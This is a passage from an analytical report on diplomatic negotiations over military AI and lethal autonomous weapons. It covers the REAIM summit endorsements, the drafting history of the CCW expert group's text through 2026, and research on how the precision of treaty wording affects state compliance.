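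The U.S. State Department's *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* (2023) listed 45 other states as endorsers that November. The total was 54 by March 2024, according to Akin's *State Department Hosts Inaugural Plenary Meeting on Responsible Military Use of AI* (2024), and DefenseScoop (2024) reported in October that it was close to 60. Nearly half of the endorsers joined after the announcement on 1 November, while the wording stayed the same. Depp credits American diplomacy for the growth.

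### The nuclear clause

The history of the nuclear clause gives less support to the idea that leaving things out attracts endorsers. SIPRI's *Advancing governance at the nexus* (2025) traces the clause to a 2022 working paper in which France, the United Kingdom and the United States committed to "maintain human control and involvement" in all actions critical to informing and carrying out decisions on using nuclear weapons.

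The United States copied this wording into its February 2023 Declaration but left it out of the November version. Depp says this was because many signatories did not want to legitimise nuclear weapons by agreeing to constrain them. If he is right, the resistance came largely from states without nuclear weapons, which objected to what the clause implied even though it would not have required them to change anything.

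The clause reappeared ten months later in the Seoul Blueprint. The text in Digital Watch's *Responsible AI in the Military Domain* has almost the same words, followed by "without prejudice to the ultimate goal of a world free of nuclear weapons". This addition meets the objection that Depp describes, because a government that wants to abolish nuclear weapons can endorse the sentence without seeming to accept them. The drafters kept the commitment in wording that both camps could accept, and sixty-one states endorsed the Blueprint.

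The clause is not very precise. "All" is strict, and "informing" seems to cover software that only advises leaders, such as a program that analyses early-warning data. But "critical" leaves it unclear how important the software has to be, and "involvement" could mean anything from making the decision to watching a screen. The clause is still a commitment about a specific and very dangerous use of AI, and the Pathways contain nothing like it.

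RSIS finds the omission unsurprising because nuclear-armed states would not want conditions on how they deploy their arsenals. That explains well why they rejected the expert commission's recommendation of a legally binding agreement on human control. It explains less well why the Blueprint's sentence was dropped, since France, the United Kingdom and the United States had written it themselves.

The vote on a 2025 UN General Assembly resolution also suggests that nuclear-armed states care about more than the content of the rule. Resolution 80/23 "demands" human control and oversight pending the elimination of nuclear weapons, and notes that France and the United Kingdom have affirmed such a policy. Yet RSIS reports that every nuclear-armed state voted against the resolution or abstained. France and the United Kingdom may have disliked other parts of it. They may also have been willing to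 declare the policy themselves but unwilling to let the Assembly demand it of them.

Removing the clause from the Pathways did not bring in more states. The Pathways have 45 endorsers, fewer than the 61 gained by the Blueprint, which included the clause. Three of the 45 are nuclear-armed states: France, Pakistan and the United Kingdom.

### Counting the endorsers

Published counts of a text's endorsers often differ, mostly because of rounding and dates. For the 2023 Call to Action, the law journal note gives 57 governments, DutchNews' *Dutch, US sign call to action over responsible use of AI* (2023) gives 60, and RSIS gives "more than 50". These figures are compatible if DutchNews rounded up. Courthouse News reported that 20 other nations at the summit had not signed by the time it closed, so roughly three-quarters of those present had signed.

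The 2024 count of endorsing states is the most reliable. Two days after hosting the summit, South Korea's Ministry of Foreign Affairs reported in *Outcome of Responsible AI in Military Domain (REAIM) Summit 2024* (2024) that 61 states had endorsed its blueprint for military AI use. Lee's Reuters report, *Sixty countries endorse 'blueprint' for AI use in military; China opts out*, rounds this to "about 60". More than 90 states sent representatives, so about two-thirds of those attending endorsed the blueprint.

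The counts for 2026 differ because states kept joining. Dawn's *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* (2026), also a Reuters report, counted 35 endorsements among the 85 countries present on 5 February, the last day of the summit. Just Security later counted 39, and RSIS counted 40 by 26 February. Spain's Ministry of Foreign Affairs keeps an undated running list with 45 names in *A Coruña Declaration* (2026). Some later commentary uses the figure of 35, including CIGI's *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails*, which also places the summit in 2025.

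| Text | First count | Latest count |
|---|---|---|
| Call to Action | 57 (February 2023) | 57 |
| US-led Declaration | 32 (1 November 2023) | Close to 60 (October 2024) |
| Blueprint | 61 (September 2024) | 61 |
| Pathways | 35 (5 February 2026) | 45 (host's running list) |

The number of endorsing states fell from 61 to 35, or 43 per cent, counting only those that had endorsed by the last day of each summit. Including the states that joined the Pathways afterwards brings the second count to 45 and the fall to 26 per cent. The later count is fairer to the Pathways as a measure of support.

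Some of the smaller discrepancies come from different counting rules. Depp gives the Declaration 31 original signatories and Steene and Jenks give 32, possibly because one total includes the United States. The 2026 Reuters report describes both the 2023 and 2024 endorsements as "excluding China", but China endorsed the Call to Action in 2023 and did not endorse the Blueprint in 2024.

These numbers support the adoption prediction on some parts of the coding, but not on total points settled. The US-led Declaration settles the largest share of its possible points, yet it has nearly as many endorsers as the Blueprint, which settles the smallest share.

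But many of those points place no burden on a government. The Declaration gets four of its nine points just for making clear that it is addressed to states or their chain of command. Wording that specifies what a government must do, and what evidence would show that it has done so, is more likely to constrain it. On these questions the Call and the Blueprint score no points, the Declaration one and the Pathways three. By this narrower measure the most demanding text does have the fewest endorsers, although the pattern depends almost entirely on the Pathways.

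### Why support fell in 2026

Neither the United States nor China endorsed the Pathways. RSIS notes that it was the first REAIM text endorsed by neither country. Russia and Israel are also missing from the list of endorsers. Observers have offered three main explanations for the wider fall in support: more specific wording, changed American policy and a loss of momentum after two earlier summits.

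Just Security argues that the absence of key states "cannot be decoupled" from the move to more detailed measures. It acknowledges that no government had officially explained its decision, so the argument is an inference from timing. Yasmin Afina, a researcher at the UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) who advised on the process, provides better evidence. She told Reuters that some were uncomfortable endorsing more concrete policies, even in a non-binding document. The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, said that governments want responsible restrictions but do not want to limit themselves compared with their adversaries, which may explain this discomfort.

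The Pathways demand too little for this explanation to be convincing. REAIM only invites states to act, and many of the new measures contain a hedge. The wording is a particularly poor explanation for the American refusal. In 2023 the United States was asking other countries to endorse legal reviews, testing, training and senior oversight in its own Declaration, and the Pathways cover much of the same ground. In November 2025 it also voted against the General Assembly's second resolution on military AI, whose main practical result was a three-day discussion, so softer wording is unlikely to have persuaded it to endorse the Pathways.

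A change in American policy better explains this. Horowitz and Kahn, in *Military AI Adoption Is Outpacing Global Cooperation*, argue that the Trump administration has unsettled American relations, especially with NATO allies, and that governments unsure of their standing struggle to sign principles that a great power might oppose. They report that the American and Chinese delegations were much smaller than in Seoul. Horowitz promoted the US-led Declaration as a Pentagon official, so he may be inclined to see American leadership as decisive. But several delegates and attendees independently told Reuters that transatlantic tension had made some countries hesitant to sign joint agreements.

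At least ten of the states that the State Department listed as endorsing the US-led Declaration in 2023 are missing from Spain's list: Kosovo, Latvia, Liberia, Libya, Lithuania, Malawi, Montenegro, North Macedonia, San Marino and Slovakia. Five of these are NATO members, and it would make sense for small allies to avoid a text that Washington had refused. However, some of the ten may not have attended. Spain does not recognise Kosovo and may not have invited it.

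Other allies were less cautious, and Canada, Denmark, France, Germany, Norway and the United Kingdom endorsed the Pathways even though the United States did not. Norway had not signed the American text when Depp wrote in March 2024.

American policy does not explain China's refusal as easily, because China had already declined to endorse the Blueprint in 2024, when the United States supported it. More specific wording explains it somewhat better, since China endorsed the broad 2023 Call but neither of its successors. But the Blueprint was hardly more demanding than the Call on the points that would constrain an army. The nuclear clause, which was new in 2024, may have deterred China, but if so, removing it from the Pathways was not enough to secure its endorsement.

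RSIS also points to lost momentum. Spain had planned the summit for the second half of 2025 but held it in February 2026, and it was the third summit to produce a document in three years. Attendance gave little sign that governments had tired of the process, since 85 states went to A Coruña, only slightly fewer than in Seoul. Governments had also voted overwhelmingly for the General Assembly's military AI resolution only three months earlier. They may still have tired of endorsing summit documents in particular.

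Some observers suggest that the UN process drew support away from REAIM. RSIS calls this misleading because REAIM's founders, the Netherlands and South Korea, also sponsored the UN resolutions as a complement to it. That shows the sponsors' intent, but other governments could still have decided that one forum was enough. GCSP, a security policy centre in Geneva, describes the existing initiatives as a patchwork in *AI in the Military Domain* (July 2026) and sees the UN talks as a possible way to consolidate them.

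These explanations can also reinforce one another. A commitment to keep audit trails is less attractive to a government if neither the United States nor China joins, so the same wording might have gained more support in 2024.

Three summits are too few to separate the effects of the wording, the American administration and the host on support. All three changed between Seoul and A Coruña, the only time support fell. Counting endorsers also gives Malta the same weight as the United States.

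The list of states that did not endorse could be more informative than the totals. If specific wording deterred them, many should have armed forces that lack legal reviews or audit trails. If American policy deterred them, many should depend heavily on American protection. Latvia and Lithuania do depend heavily on it, but their armed forces may well lack legal reviews or audit trails too.

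## How the wording changed in the autonomous weapons talks, 2024 to 2026

A count of endorsers shows which governments accepted a finished text, but not what they gave up to get it. The autonomous weapons talks in Geneva provide better evidence of those concessions because the GGE worked on a single document for three years and dated its drafts. Its mandate was to formulate by consensus "a set of elements of an instrument" (United Nations, 2025). The group's chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, put forward a "rolling text" in 2024, and delegations argued over it until the last night of the last session.

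That session produced a consensus report, CCW/GGE.1/2026/3, dated 4 September 2026. The chair proposed to "stop the clock", a diplomatic device for working past a deadline, and the meeting ended in the early hours of 5 September, according to Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026).

Much of the evidence about the final week comes from the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), a set of speech-recognition transcripts that the UN warns are not official records. The software writes LAWS as "laws", and it wrote "controlling human judgment" where the chair almost certainly said "control and human judgment". The transcripts are good enough to show a delegation's position, but the delegation's written statement is a better guide to its exact words.

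### "Control and human judgement"

Campaigners for a treaty ask for "meaningful human control", a phrase that the British group Article 36 brought into the debate in 2013. Pentagon policy has referred to "appropriate levels of human judgment" since 2012. States began annual meetings on LAWS under the CCW in 2014 and turned them into a formal expert group, the GGE, in 2017 (Congressional Research Service, 2025). For most of its last three years, the GGE used the phrase "context-appropriate human judgement and control", which in effect combined "judgement" from the Pentagon's wording with "control" from the campaigners'.

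In the final week, Panama's delegate told the group that human control was not "new or vague" but the result of more than ten years of discussion. Panama was right that the idea was not new, but its clarity is more doubtful. Reaching Critical Will's *Group of Governmental Experts on autonomous weapons digs into details* (2025) reports that delegates were still debating what human control meant a year before their deadline.

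The December 2025 draft by the GGE on LAWS listed measures that gave the phrase some content. Under the draft, states should keep each system under a responsible chain of command, be able to deactivate it in time or equip it to disable itself, and confine it to a defined perimeter. They should also limit the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of engagements it can undertake on its own.

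During the last session the chair proposed "control and human judgement" instead, and moved the idea of context to its own paragraph. "Human" had described both nouns, but in the new order it describes only judgement. Control could then include a geofence, which is software that stops a drone from leaving a set area.

Israel's delegate said the country wanted the change because presenting "human judgment and control" as a single concept could lead readers to infer a duty to keep a weapon under human control while it operates. In Israel's view, people may also exercise judgement when they design a system, set its limits or plan a mission.

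Other delegations accepted the same words for conflicting reasons. Greece preferred the old wording but could support the new one because "the text clarifies that such control is exercised by humans". The United Kingdom supported it because "human mechanisms of control are only one facet" of the controls that IHL may require, although it insisted on human judgement in applying the law. This is constructive ambiguity, because the two governments agreed on a phrase while disagreeing about whose control it refers to. The phrase also meets the test for deliberateness, because the drafts show the change and a delegation that wanted it gave its reason on the record.

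The dispute about continuous supervision was narrower than the arguments over wording suggest. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes IHL and has long sought binding rules on these weapons, told the United Nations meeting that IHL requires people to control a weapon's effects in the circumstances of each attack, but not necessarily to control the weapon directly. Israel was therefore trying to avoid a duty that the ICRC was not asking for. The drafters could have written one plain sentence requiring control over effects and stating that continuous supervision was not required, though Israel might have objected to that as well.

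Singapore objected on practical grounds to a proposal that people must be able to give effect to their judgement "throughout the operation of the system". It gave the example of air defence, where an incoming missile leaves only seconds to react. A government can make that argument in good faith. The objection also shows that delegations settled for loose wording even though a stricter alternative had been proposed.

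A more serious disagreement was over whether all the measures listed under the phrase were required. The ICRC maintained that "they are all required", even if the details vary from case to case. Canada did not believe that the measures were "existing or cumulative obligations" and wanted states to choose among them according to circumstances. Bangladesh complained that hedges such as "can limit" and "include inter alia" could make essential safeguards optional. If Canada is right, a state could skip the limit on duration and still comply. Even on the ICRC's reading, the measures are undemanding because they set no maximum area or length of time for an autonomous weapon to operate, as the ICRC's delegate pointed out.

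### "A combination ... operating together"

The definition of a LAWS, which the group called a "characterization" to avoid suggesting that it was final, changed in several places at once.

| Draft | How the parts must relate | What the system does |
|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | "Integrated combination" | "Identify and/or select", and engage |
| December 2025 | "Functionally integrated combination" | "Identify, select, and engage" |
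| June 2026 | Weapons and "functionally integrated technological components" | "Identify, select, and engage" |
| September 2026 | A combination "operating together" | "Capable of identifying, selecting, and engaging", in a way that causes loss of life |

On 31 August, the chair defended "operating together", saying that it "ultimately conveys the same meaning" as the old language while avoiding terms that "may be understood differently by different delegations". The international lawyer Aurel Sari reports and disputes the chair's claim in *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026). Sari had already quoted the June wording in a working paper on target selection (Sari, 2026).

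Sari starts with the example of a military weather station that supplies data to a missile battery. The battery can fire without the data, so the station is not functionally integrated with it and would not be part of the weapon system under the old wording. But the two may well be "operating together".

The problem is greater in a network, where one sensor may detect a target, a program may confirm it and any of several launchers may strike it, with the roles changing from one attack to the next. Sari argues that because the new definition depends on what a combination of components can do, equipment that is not itself a weapon or means of warfare could count as part of a LAWS merely because it might contribute to an attack. States bound by Additional Protocol I might then have to include it in their legal reviews.

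If Sari is right, the looser wording made the text broader and potentially more burdensome. Governments can cite the chair's assurance that nothing changed to justify reviewing less, or cite the plain wording to press a rival to review more. Writing on EJIL: Talk!, Sari says it is unclear whether anyone intended the wider scope.

The change of wording was certainly deliberate, since the chair gave his reason in public, but it is less clear that it was constructive ambiguity. He said he wanted to drop a term that delegations read in different ways. Dropping such a term normally makes a text clearer, but it helps only if delegations agree on what the replacement means. On 4 September, before the group adopted the definition, the chair read out a list of "understandings" about it, according to the United Nations transcript. They covered capability, effects and groups of targets, but not "operating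 together".

He was firm that the definition depended on a system's capability, not on its primary function or intended purpose. He recorded that the group had considered proposals to use those criteria but had not adopted them. Those criteria would have let a state exclude a weapon by describing it as mainly defensive or mainly for use with an operator.

The chair also had to deal with the reference to loss of life. The December draft had stated that a system still counted as a LAWS even if its user only destroyed objects or caused injury with it. By September the main sentence included the words "results in loss of life", which a reader could take to exclude an attack on an unoccupied radar. He told delegates to read that sentence together with a subparagraph about effects, so that the two cover any system capable of killing in this way whenever someone uses it.

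He explained that a "specific group of targets" means targets that personnel have picked out themselves, such as a particular formation. If personnel give the system only a class of targets and it determines which objects to strike, the system still falls within the definition. This affects the two armies in the earlier example about appropriate human judgement, because an army that sends drones to find and destroy any armoured vehicle in an area is using LAWS, even if it says that a commander chose the targets.

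These clarifications make the definition considerably more useful. But the chair only read them aloud, so they have less authority than an agreed statement attached to a treaty. When he invited comments, Turkey's delegate recorded her country's view that paragraph 25, which contains the definition, was descriptive and "without prejudice to future understandings".

### Requirements that disappeared

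Language on predictability, reliability and traceability was removed from the GGE's drafts and restored more than once. Deleting a requirement leaves later readers nothing to interpret, unlike wording it vaguely. Acheson (2026) reported in *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1* that participants in a January 2026 online consultation complained that agreed language on these subjects was missing from the December draft.

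By July the chair had restored the wording. The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) describes a paragraph 39(c) that required predictability, reliability, traceability and explainability in how LAWS operate. The ICRC said the related duty to make targeting functions "adequately predictable and reliable" was essential to meaningful human control.

These words were also vague, since "adequately" set no threshold. But a tester could run a system through a thousand simulated engagements and count how often it attacked something unexpected. Traceability would be even easier to check, because the tester would only need to see whether a log linked an attack to the data behind it.

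On 3 September, with a day and a half left, the chair issued another draft. According to the United Nations transcript, he acknowledged that some delegations did not accept certain terms in paragraph 39 as agreed under IHL or as having a shared interpretation. He kept the terms because they mattered to many other delegations, and added an explanation of what each required. Armenia welcomed the safeguards on reliability the same day.

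The group then removed the requirement that systems be predictable and reliable. Press accounts of the deletion do not mention traceability or explainability, though the ICRC describes all four requirements as part of one subparagraph. A week later, the chair summarised what remained of the text on a weapon's life cycle as requiring states to ensure that the use and anticipated effects of LAWS "can be understood". The wording does not specify who must be able to understand them or how well.

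One defence of the deletion is that a weapon that behaved erratically could still breach another rule. The July draft also prohibited the use of LAWS whose effects in an attack cannot be anticipated and limited as IHL requires, and on the final evening Turkey still listed that paragraph among those worded with "must". But that rule concerns a particular attack, so outsiders could usually apply it only after it happened, whereas a reliability requirement would have applied during testing.

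The deletion was plainly deliberate. Lack of time is a poor explanation, because the same subject had already disappeared once and come back. Technical uncertainty explains the deletion only partly. If delegations had objected only because nobody knew what "predictable" meant, the chair's explanation should have helped. They may have disliked his explanation, but that would be a disagreement about the rule.

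The chair removed a paragraph on making and transferring weapons for a different reason. The December draft said that states "shall refrain from" manufacturing, acquiring, stockpiling or transferring LAWS that they could not use lawfully. On 3 September the chair told delegates that some of them could not accept "shall" because it sounded like a treaty, and that "should" might weaken existing obligations. He therefore left the subject to future negotiations. Austria and Brazil regretted this.

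His choice shows that vague wording can carry risks. Hedged wording would have kept the subject in the text, but it might have let states argue that an existing duty had become optional. Omitting the subject avoided that risk but left no agreed rule on production or transfer.

By the final week, the text no longer included some other checkable details. Portugal, Ireland and Egypt, supported by the ICRC, asked the chair to restore the limit on the number of engagements, the only item in the December list that an observer could count. The ICRC also wanted to restrict LAWS to targets that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships. It contrasted these with a civilian bus that carries soldiers in the morning and may be back in civilian use by the time a weapon strikes it.

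Some revisions loosened the text, but others were meant to make it more precise. The chair cited "unhelpful ambiguity" in replacing words such as "substantially" with "material", though lawyers may doubt that "material" is much clearer.

### The last fifteen hours

Several news outlets reported that the United States and Russia cut safeguards from the text in the final hours. Two of these articles, *US and Russia Led Efforts to Drop 'Human Review Safeguards'* (Yu, 2026) and *U.S. and Russia remove ethical safeguards from draft U.N. agreement* (NV, 2026), relay the same Washington Post report of 26 September, so they should count as one piece of evidence. According to NV, the Post relied on three sources familiar with the talks and on documents it had reviewed.

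According to the Post, the two countries each brought about ten legal experts to a closed meeting, nearly twice as many people as other delegations had. They rewrote the text faster than small delegations could respond. They removed the words "predictable and reliable", as well as provisions on ethical considerations and on human review before an attack on AI-selected targets. One source called it "a death of a thousand cuts". Neither government answered the newspaper's questions.

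Two independent accounts also describe late changes to the text. On 5 September the director of the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots told Reuters that the text had been "substantially diluted in the last hours", according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *States Reach Agreement at Autonomous Weapons Talks in Geneva*. Austria, which took part in the talks, told a preparatory meeting the following week that "a few delegations" had brought fundamental changes at the last minute and that the group had deleted important paragraphs. Its statement is in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*.

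Austria did not name the delegations. The Post's anonymous sources remain the main evidence that the United States and Russia led the cuts, though the claim fits what both governments were saying publicly. On the last day, Le Poidevin (2026) reported for Reuters in *Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome* that the two countries' opposition threatened an agreement. Two diplomats told Le Poidevin that Washington had formally approached at least six countries about the draft. One of the diplomats took this as a sign that the United States wanted consensus.

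The Post also observed that some of the deleted clauses resembled the Pentagon's 2023 guidelines, which required human judgement in the review of autonomous weapons. President Trump had ordered an update of that policy in June 2026. The US government is unlikely to have considered such clauses unworkable while its own forces were operating under similar ones. It may have objected to accepting them internationally, or have expected to drop them at home.

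### Joining consensus with reservations

Turkey gave the most direct evidence that soft wording secured a government's agreement. Its delegate said on 4 September that the qualifiers in the report's recommendations were "essential for us to join consensus". She then recorded a series of interpretive statements:

- References to control and human judgement create no legal standard beyond existing IHL, and do not require constant direct control of a weapon at every phase of its use.
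- "Must" reflects only obligations that a state already has. Turkey has not joined Additional Protocol I, so the paragraph on legal reviews does not bind it to that treaty's rules.
- The text does not prevent a system from acting autonomously within limits that a person has authorised in advance.
- Nothing in it requires a state to share source code or training data.
- The group's work should not become the basis for a binding instrument.

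Turkey had an interest in presenting its consent as conditional on the qualifiers, and it might have joined without them. But if its reading is correct, the paragraphs on human control place no new obligations on Turkey.

Russia took a similar position. It told the preparatory meeting that human control was important for compliance with IHL, and that states should decide its "specific forms and methods" for themselves. A treaty supporter could agree that human control is important, but letting states decide what form it takes would make each government the judge of its own compliance.

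Austria asked the same meeting for legal clarity and warned against "a myriad of national approaches and interpretations". By then, Turkey and Russia had each given their own interpretation. The United Kingdom seemed untroubled by the prospect of differing interpretations. It had told the GGE on 3 September that the text would prompt discussion among lawyers and technical experts seeking to understand the principles it captured. France and Portugal both stressed that the text was not a treaty, and Portugal concluded that delegations therefore had more room to be flexible.

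The ICRC's position shows why supporters of strict rules might accept such a text. The ICRC wanted a ban on autonomous weapons that target people, which the July draft lacked, but it urged states to preserve the draft as a baseline and start negotiating a treaty from it. It defended the draft partly because of details, including the requirement of predictability, that were missing from the weaker text the group adopted.

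Bargaining by consensus favoured the delegations that could do without an agreement. On 3 September Switzerland described the draft as the minimum basis for moving forward and warned that diluting it further would jeopardise the whole package. Brazil called further dilution "untenable". The draft was diluted further anyway, and neither country blocked the report. A state that wants rules may prefer even a weak text to none, so its threat to walk away is hard to believe, while a state content with existing law can make the same threat credibly.

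### The November mandate

The GGE's report left the group's future to the CCW's Seventh Review Conference, which met in Geneva in November 2026. Before it met, on 29 October, the General Assembly's First Committee had voted 163 to 5, with nine abstentions, to call on the CCW to "advance to negotiations on an instrument". The United States, Russia, Belarus, Israel and North Korea voted against, according to *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (Løvold, 2026). A year earlier, the committee had asked the GGE only to complete its elements "with a view to future negotiation" (Stop Killer Robots, 2025).

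Even the stronger resolution used the open term "an instrument", which may mean a treaty or a set of voluntary guidelines. This probably explains part of the gap between the 163 votes and the 98 states that campaigners counted as supporting a binding instrument or open to one. The figures are not directly comparable, because states outside the CCW also vote in the Assembly.

The proposals for the new mandate became less definite as the decision approached.

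| Mandate | Task | End date | Legal form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven states' proposal, October | Negotiate for 25 days | 2027 | Draft protocol |
| Peruvian committee chair's proposal, 23 October | Negotiate for 15 days in each of two years | 2028 | Draft protocol |
| Conference decision, 21 November | "Elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" | 2028 | Undecided |

The word "protocol" would have settled the legal form, because a protocol to the CCW binds the states that join it. Under the mandate adopted in November, the experts instead write the rules first and then recommend a legal form. Løvold reported that Russia refused the word "negotiate". This meets the strictest test for whether vague wording is deliberate, because the clearer word was already in the draft.

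JURIST reported that the United States favoured voluntary norms and that Russia argued international humanitarian law already governs autonomous weapons. Seven states proposed a binding protocol: Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama.

European governments took different positions. Three of them were among the seven, and Norway had asked in October for a strong mandate covering "prohibitions and regulations". France had been ready to accept the GGE's text as it stood on 3 September. After the text was adopted, the United Kingdom's main concern was preserving the consensus. The Swiss ambassador, Julien Thöni, who presided over the conference, defended the outcome as a "significant step forward" because the consensus rule had made an immediate treaty mandate impossible.

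Thöni's argument is strong. The GGE's mandate expired in 2026, and if any party had blocked a new one, the group would have had no authority to continue. The United States and Russia had just voted against negotiations in the General Assembly, where they could not stop them, yet they accepted two more years of drafting in the CCW, where they could have blocked it. The decision keeps the countries whose weapons matter most in the talks and preserves a text that already includes a broad definition of LAWS. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called it a "significant achievement", though she conceded that the glass could look half empty, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026).

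Critics reply that two more years of talks will not settle the dispute, because a lack of study did not cause it. Austria had warned in September that "another deliberative mandate" would resolve none of the outstanding issues. Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on AI, complained that states had agreed to talk for a fourteenth year while such weapons "enable atrocities". Activists told the Associated Press that armed drones able to strike targets independently were already used in some conflicts, although not yet widely. If that use spreads before 2028, more governments will have weapons and doctrine to protect, and a strict rule will be harder to agree on.

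The mandate postpones the main dispute, as its critics say. Russia told the preparatory meeting that its position on regulation "remains unchanged", and no technical finding in the next two years is likely to change it. But voting down the compromise would not have produced a treaty in the CCW either. It might have pushed the treaty's supporters to negotiate elsewhere without the military powers. Belgium had hinted at this in October when it warned that failure to adopt a treaty mandate would weaken confidence in the convention.

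The open wording therefore gave states more time to negotiate, but how much harm it does depends on how they use that time. Drafters could still restore a reliability requirement or decide which human control measures are compulsory. However, opponents can block a binding rule simply by withholding their agreement, and the CCW has not adopted a protocol since 2003.

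## Statistical studies of precise and flexible wording

The negotiating record shows how the text on autonomous weapons became looser. Researchers cannot yet study how looser wording would affect what armies do, because governments do not have a finished instrument to comply with. Human rights bodies and the European Union, however, have given governments both clear and vague instructions for many years. Researchers have checked how governments responded, but it is hard to tell how much of the response was due to the wording.

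### The selection problem

Governments may comply less with vague clauses for reasons other than the vagueness. Negotiators tend to use vague wording on the subjects that divide them most, and governments might comply poorly on those subjects under any wording.

Suppose an agreement has 100 clauses, half on easy subjects and half on hard ones. States comply with 80 per cent of the easy clauses and 20 per cent of the hard ones, regardless of wording. Negotiators write 40 of the easy clauses precisely, but only 10 of the hard ones. States then comply with 68 per cent of the precise clauses and 32 per cent of the vague ones. A researcher who compared only those two figures would wrongly attribute the 36-point difference to precise wording.

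Selection can also make precise wording look less effective than it is. A precise request to abolish the death penalty requires far more of some governments than a vague request to continue promoting human rights, which any government can meet with little effort. If precise requests are usually more demanding, governments will carry out fewer of them even if precision itself improves compliance.

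Researchers can try to measure how hard each subject is and adjust for it, but they may measure it badly. Random assignment avoids this problem. In his experiment with lawyers, Canfil independently varied the precision of a treaty, the novelty of a hypothetical technology and whether the client government had a strong interest in a permissive answer. The lawyers competed for prizes by writing persuasive briefs. Because each lawyer received a treaty at random, a difference in subject cannot explain the results. But the experiment does not show what a government would do after reading a brief, which is only advice.

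### An agreement drafted in three days

Researchers cannot randomly assign the wording of agreements to governments, but an unusual negotiation can approximate random assignment. Linos and Pegram (2016), in *The Language of Compromise in International Agreements*, found such a negotiation in the history of the Paris Principles, a non-binding UN text that recommends how states should design national human rights institutions. These are independent agencies that states set up to protect human rights, for example by investigating abuses or advising on legislation.

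Governments usually take almost a decade to negotiate a human rights treaty, which gives their diplomats time to soften terms that would cause problems at home. The Paris Principles were drafted at a three-day workshop in October 1991. Fifty people from 35 countries attended, but few represented governments, partly because hardly anyone expected the workshop to produce a document. Four participants, from the Australian, French, Mexican and Philippine human rights institutions, wrote a draft in private. The others adopted it unanimously on the last day without debate, and the UN General Assembly endorsed it two years later without changing it or taking a vote.

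The drafters knew too little to reserve flexible wording for the provisions governments would resist. They knew especially little about the ombudsman model common in Latin America, in which a single official investigates citizens' complaints. One person close to the talks recalled that "we literally did not know that the Spanish Defensor del Pueblo existed". Features typical of ombudsmen therefore tended to be weakly worded or left out.

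Linos and Pegram compiled data on 22 possible safeguards in the institutions of 107 countries when each was founded. They classed eight safeguards, such as establishing the institution by law and letting it open its own investigations, as firmly recommended because the Principles describe them precisely, without options or conditions, usually with the verb "shall". They classed nine as flexibly recommended, usually with "may", including the powers to hear individual complaints and to compel testimony. The Principles leave out the other five, such as protecting officials from dismissal without cause. "Flexible" here covers both vague terms and hedges, so the results don't show the separate effect of each. A second scholar put 21 of the 22 safeguards in the same classes.

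Linos and Pegram then checked whether the firm safeguards had simply been easier to adopt. Institutions founded before the workshop had, on average, 63 per cent of the safeguards that became firm and 64 per cent of those that became flexible. Experts rated the difficulty of adopting the firm safeguards at 2.54 on a five-point scale and the flexible ones at 2.53. They rated the firm safeguards as somewhat more important, which could help explain why states adopted them. But the experts gave these ratings some twenty years after the workshop, when the Principles may have influenced their opinions. The main result also held after Linos and Pegram adjusted for importance.

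### What governments did with firm and flexible terms

The analysis limited to institutions founded after the workshop gives the cleanest comparison, because it compares safeguards within the same countries. The estimated probability that a state adopted a safeguard was 74 per cent if the Principles firmly recommended it and 55 per cent if they did not mention it. A flexible recommendation, worded with "may", had no detectably different effect than no mention at all.

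Firm wording made more difference in authoritarian states than in democracies. Authoritarian states had a 42 per cent probability of adopting a safeguard that the Principles omitted and an 81 per cent probability of adopting one that the Principles firmly recommended. For democracies, the probabilities were 60 and 73 per cent.

Linos and Pegram also compared institutions founded before and after the workshop. The table shows the estimated probability that an institution had a given safeguard.

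| States | Firm safeguards, before | Firm safeguards, after | Flexible safeguards, before | Flexible safeguards, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 65% | 78% | 65% | 58% |
| Democracies | 65% | 76% | 65% | 64% |
| Authoritarian states | 65% | 81% | 64% | 44% |

The bottom row suggests that authoritarian governments cut flexible safeguards while adding firm ones. A government of this kind that wants to look respectable but fears a powerful watchdog might adopt every firm safeguard and fewer of the flexible ones. With eight firm and nine flexible safeguards, the percentages imply that a typical authoritarian institution gained between one and two firm safeguards and lost nearly two flexible ones. The agreement would then have changed which powers the watchdog had without increasing their number.

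This second finding is less certain because it rests on a comparison of different countries, only 30 of which were authoritarian. Safeguards that the Principles did not mention also seem to have become rarer in authoritarian states, although that change could be due to chance. The authoritarian states that founded institutions later may have wanted weaker ones. Linos and Pegram call the before-and-after results more tentative for similar reasons.

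A government can use a flexible term against the purpose of a text, as Chile did when it designed its institution in 2009. A minister argued that the institution did not need the power to hear individual complaints because the Paris Principles did not treat that power as indispensable. A UN representative objected that it would be the only such institution in Latin America without the power, but the institution did not get it. Campaigners who would normally cite an international standard argued against applying this one strictly, because regional practice was stronger.

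Linos and Pegram suspect that firm safeguards spread partly because a network of national institutions gave an "A" grade to institutions that had all of these safeguards. The grade brought only status and speaking rights in some UN bodies, but it was a simple fact that campaigners could use to embarrass a government. This kind of grading needs firm terms, because without them a grader has little to check.

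The firm wording may also have reduced participation. Linos and Pegram studied a dozen countries that lacked an active institution even though they would have expected one. Civil war, dictatorship or isolation explained most of these cases, and softer wording would probably not have helped. But they found tentative evidence that China, Iran and Pakistan might have acted sooner if the firm recommendations had been more flexible. All three are large countries and two have nuclear weapons, so a similar loss of participation would matter in a military agreement.

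Governments did not bargain over the Paris Principles, which is the source of both the study's strength and its main weakness. They may have felt less attached to the softer clauses than to wording they had negotiated themselves. Linos and Pegram accept that their finding on flexible terms might not apply as well to ordinary agreements, but they expect their finding on firm terms to be stronger there.

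### Recommendations that states can refuse

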